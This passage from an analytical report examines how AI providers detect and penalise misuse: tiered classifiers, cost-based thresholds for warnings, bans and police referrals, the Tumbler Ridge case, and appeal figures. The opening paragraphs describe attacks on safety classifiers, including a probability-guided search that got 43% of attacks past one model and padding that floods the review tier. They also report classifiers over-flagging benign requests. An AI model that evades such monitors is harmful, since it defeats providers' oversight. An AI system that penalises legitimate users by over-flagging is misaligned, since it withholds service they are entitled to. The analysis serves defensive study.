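The ranges cover the seven kinds of attack. As Kisielewicz and colleagues point out, these attacks are public, so the companies may have trained their models on them. The last column shows what the budgets mean for a busy website. If it gets a million harmless requests a day, even the stricter budget sends 1,000 to the slow tier. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take people 500 hours a day, so the second reviewer at this scale has to be another model. At a 5% budget, one harmless request in 20 goes to the slow tier, which becomes the larger expense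 once an examination costs more than 20 calls to the fast model.

Kisielewicz and colleagues also made "benign twins" of attack requests by replacing the harmful part with an ordinary value, and Jev still escalated 37% of them. Its decisions evidently depended partly on the form of the request, so a second model that reads the same request could make the same errors.

Running the same model twice on a request helps only if its errors vary. An automated search guided by Jev's probabilities got 43% of the unfamiliar attacks past Jev within 300 queries. When Jev was rerun on the successful requests, it escalated them in 60% of its answers. Clef gives the same answer every time, so rerunning it would catch none of the 26% of attacks that got past it.

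An attacker can also try to overload the slow tier. When Kisielewicz and colleagues padded harmless requests with meaningless parameters, Clef escalated 97% of them. A website can block or slow down blatant attacks before they reach the models, but it can't simply block unusual requests, because real customers send them too. An attacker could do the same to an account monitor with many decoy accounts that look suspicious but are harmless. Reviewing similar alerts together would reduce the effect, as would reserving some of each day's reviews for randomly chosen accounts.

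Improving the first stage can save as much work as adding a second. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool but find roughly as many abusive ones. Reviewers would have about half as many images to examine, and each would be nearly twice as likely to be abusive.

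Early results from other companies show how much the precision of such a tool depends on how precision is defined. At the image-generation company fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The other three-quarters weren't necessarily flagged in error, since a company may respond to a real violation with something milder than a ban.

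### The cost of a wrong action and of a miss

Reviewers rarely reach certainty, so a provider needs a rule for how likely misuse must be before it acts. Let $p$ be the probability that an account is misusing the service. Acting against a benign account has a cost $C_{FP}$, and failing to act against a misusing one has a cost $C_{FN}$. The expected cost of acting is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and the expected cost of doing nothing is $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is cheaper when $p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}$, which rearranges to

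$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

If missing a case of misuse is nine times as bad as acting on a false alarm, the provider should act when misuse is more than 10% likely. Only this ratio matters, so the provider doesn't have to express either harm in money.

$C_{FN}$ should include only the harm that the action would prevent. A one-day suspension prevents less than a ban does, but it also does less damage to an innocent customer, so the two need different thresholds. The table gives made-up costs for the invented service, in units of the nuisance of one delayed reply:

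| Action | Cost if the account is benign | Harm prevented if it is misusing | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the previous action above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Delay the reply for more checks | 1 | 99 | 1% | 1% |
| Warning | 10 | 190 | 5% | 9% |
| One-day suspension | 100 | 400 | 20% | 30% |
| Ban | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 60% |
| Ban and police referral | 10,000 | 2,000 | 83% | 90% |

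The last column applies when all the actions are available. A ban is better than doing nothing once misuse is more than 50% likely. But at 55%, a suspension is better than a ban, because the additional misuse harm that a ban prevents (600) isn't enough to justify the additional harm it does to an innocent customer (900). The threshold for moving up a step is the additional harm to an innocent customer divided by the sum of the two, which is 60% for moving from a suspension to a ban.

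By these numbers, an alert under the any-flag rule, which has a precision of 1.2%, justifies only a delayed reply until someone has reviewed the account. Under the three-flag rule, automatic suspension would be a mistake for many accounts, even though the rule's precision of 41% appears high enough to justify it. This is because $p$ has to be the probability for the particular account, and an account with exactly three flags is almost certainly benign.

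The thresholds also depend on the type of harm. If the misuse is a planned killing, a ban may prevent very little, since the person doesn't need a chatbot to carry it out, but a police referral might prevent a great deal. With the harm prevented set at 90,000 instead of 2,000, a referral would be better than doing nothing at only a 10% probability of misuse. So the order of the thresholds in the table doesn't hold for every type of harm, and for some threats a provider could reasonably call the police about an account that it isn't yet sure enough to ban.

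When reviewers can't open every account worth opening, the same reasoning suggests ranking alerts by expected harm instead of probability. A 1% chance of preventing 100,000 units of harm has a higher expected value than a 90% chance of preventing 100 units.

The rule adds up harms without regard to who suffers them, a weakness that better estimates wouldn't fix. If missing a case of weapons development did 99 times as much harm as a wrongful ban, the rule would support banning 99 innocent people to stop one guilty one, and the innocent would mostly be the toxicologists and security researchers whom classifiers flag repeatedly. A provider that finds this unacceptable can put a separate limit on any benign customer's risk of a ban.

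### OpenAI's graded penalties

OpenAI's published steps mostly run from mild to severe. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the severity of a violation and past violations among the factors that decide the penalty. Under the cost rule, greater severity makes a miss more harmful, and a history of violations makes the latest alert more likely to be correct.

OpenAI describes delaying replies as an "initial, lower-consequence intervention" for businesses that build on its models. The user sees none of the reply until additional checks pass, and never sees it if they fail. For a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks the individual user if the business supplies identifiers. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if such requests continue beyond a set time, usually seven days. OpenAI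 can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so a wrong block does more harm than one it could lift, which is a reason to require stronger evidence before blocking.

Consumer accounts face similar escalating penalties, from warnings to temporary suspensions to permanent closures, and OpenAI lets users appeal each one. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user appears to be fixating on violence, and that it may pause the account after several such chats, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. Ending one chat is a mild penalty, so it makes sense to automate it at a fairly low threshold. But the pause depends on the number of ended chats, so a crime novelist who uses ChatGPT every day could eventually trigger it unless old incidents expire.

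The company took a similar approach to requests for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, announced interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. According to Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, ChatGPT removes the flagged conversation, shows a warning and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a report to the authorities.

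OpenAI's Help Centre is less definite about the pause. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, the Help Centre says OpenAI may suspend the account "in some cases" and gives no standard length. The user can appeal, but an appeal doesn't by itself restore access. The measures cover personal accounts but not business or school workspaces, where a suspension could interrupt other people's work.

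These steps concern requests. For the material itself, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) state that the company reports apparent abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Strong evidence makes it easier to justify such a serious step. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the same centre in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known images and 2,018 came from a classifier that detects new ones. A match is much less likely to be wrong than a classification of a new image.

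### Police referrals and Tumbler Ridge

A police referral is the hardest of these actions to undo. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps that lead to one. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time.

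OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's post of 30 October, notes that the company gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for an earlier quarter. Without outcomes, readers can't tell how many of the referrals were justified.

Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, puts the usual number in earlier years at about 15 to 30 a year. At the new rate OpenAI would make more than 800 a year, which by a rough comparison is at least 27 times as many. Violent intent among its users can hardly have grown that much, so the company has probably lowered its threshold, improved its detection or both.

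The change followed a case that OpenAI did not refer to the police. A user described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and employees who read the messages wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. In February 2026, the user allegedly carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people. Victims' families have filed seven lawsuits. OpenAI says it would have referred the account under its current procedures.

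Mint also describes a Texas teenager who role-played a school shooting with ChatGPT for hours and uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI didn't refer that case either, and as far as its employees know, the teenager has not harmed anyone. At the time, the company argued that over-enforcement also harms people, such as a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced.

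The right threshold depends on how many equally alarming accounts lead to nothing, which a single disaster can't show. If one in 1,000 such accounts leads to an attack, the cost rule supports referring all of them only if a missed attack is more than 999 times as bad as a wrongful referral. Many people would accept that ratio when comparing a mass shooting with a brief police visit, but it becomes much harder to accept if a referral leads to jail.

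*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes one of the two cases that OpenAI linked to as evidence that its referrals help. A Brazilian farmer was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and now wears an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only the man's own messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it's false, an innocent man was jailed. Sending investigators the whole conversation would be a practical safeguard, as the lawyer's complaint suggests.

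### What appeals reveal about mistakes

Anthropic publishes how many bans its users appeal against and how many it reverses. These are the figures from four editions of Anthropic's Transparency Hub:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals that succeeded | Bans reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
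| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. The totals mix many kinds of violation and don't show which explanation is right.

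If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 42,000 of the bans in early 2026 were wrong. The true number is probably higher, because some innocent users never appeal and some appeal without success. If a share $a$ of wrongly banned users appeal, and a share $v$ of those appeals succeed, then

$$\text{wrongful bans} = \frac{\text{reversals}}{a \times v}.$$

If half of wrongly banned users appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, there would be 105,000 wrongful bans, or 0.9% of the total. If only a tenth appeal and half of those succeed, there would be 840,000, or 7.4%. Both estimates are compatible with the published figures, so 0.37% is only a lower limit on the share of bans that are wrongful.

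People have many reasons not to appeal a ban. Opening a new account may be quicker, and someone who rarely used the service may not notice the ban. People probably appeal short suspensions even less often, since a one-day suspension may be over before anyone reads the appeal.

An unsuccessful appeal doesn't prove that the ban was right. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a recruiter claims to have lost a ChatGPT account after pasting in security specialists' résumés that mentioned penetration testing and exploit development. The recruiter suspects that nobody read the appeal, because the refusal was a standard message. Nobody has confirmed this story, but the failure it describes is plausible. If the same model, or a hurried reviewer with the same information, handles both the ban and the appeal, the appeal will tend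 to repeat the original error.

Review capacity also limits appeals. At the invented service's pace of 30 minutes per review, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals would have occupied about 276 full-time reviewers for six months. Examining all 11.4 million banned accounts at that pace would have taken almost 8,000 reviewers, so probably either software made most of those decisions or staff banned linked accounts in large groups.

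Even a perfect appeals process would miss most of the false positives that matter for setting an alert threshold. When a reviewer clears an innocent account, the customer never learns of the alert and so can't appeal, but the review still took half an hour. Appeals also can't give a false-positive rate, because that requires the number of benign accounts, which Anthropic's figures don't include. A provider can better estimate wrongful bans by having experienced staff re-examine a random sample of bans, whether or not the users complained, and false alerts by counting the alerts that reviewers clear.
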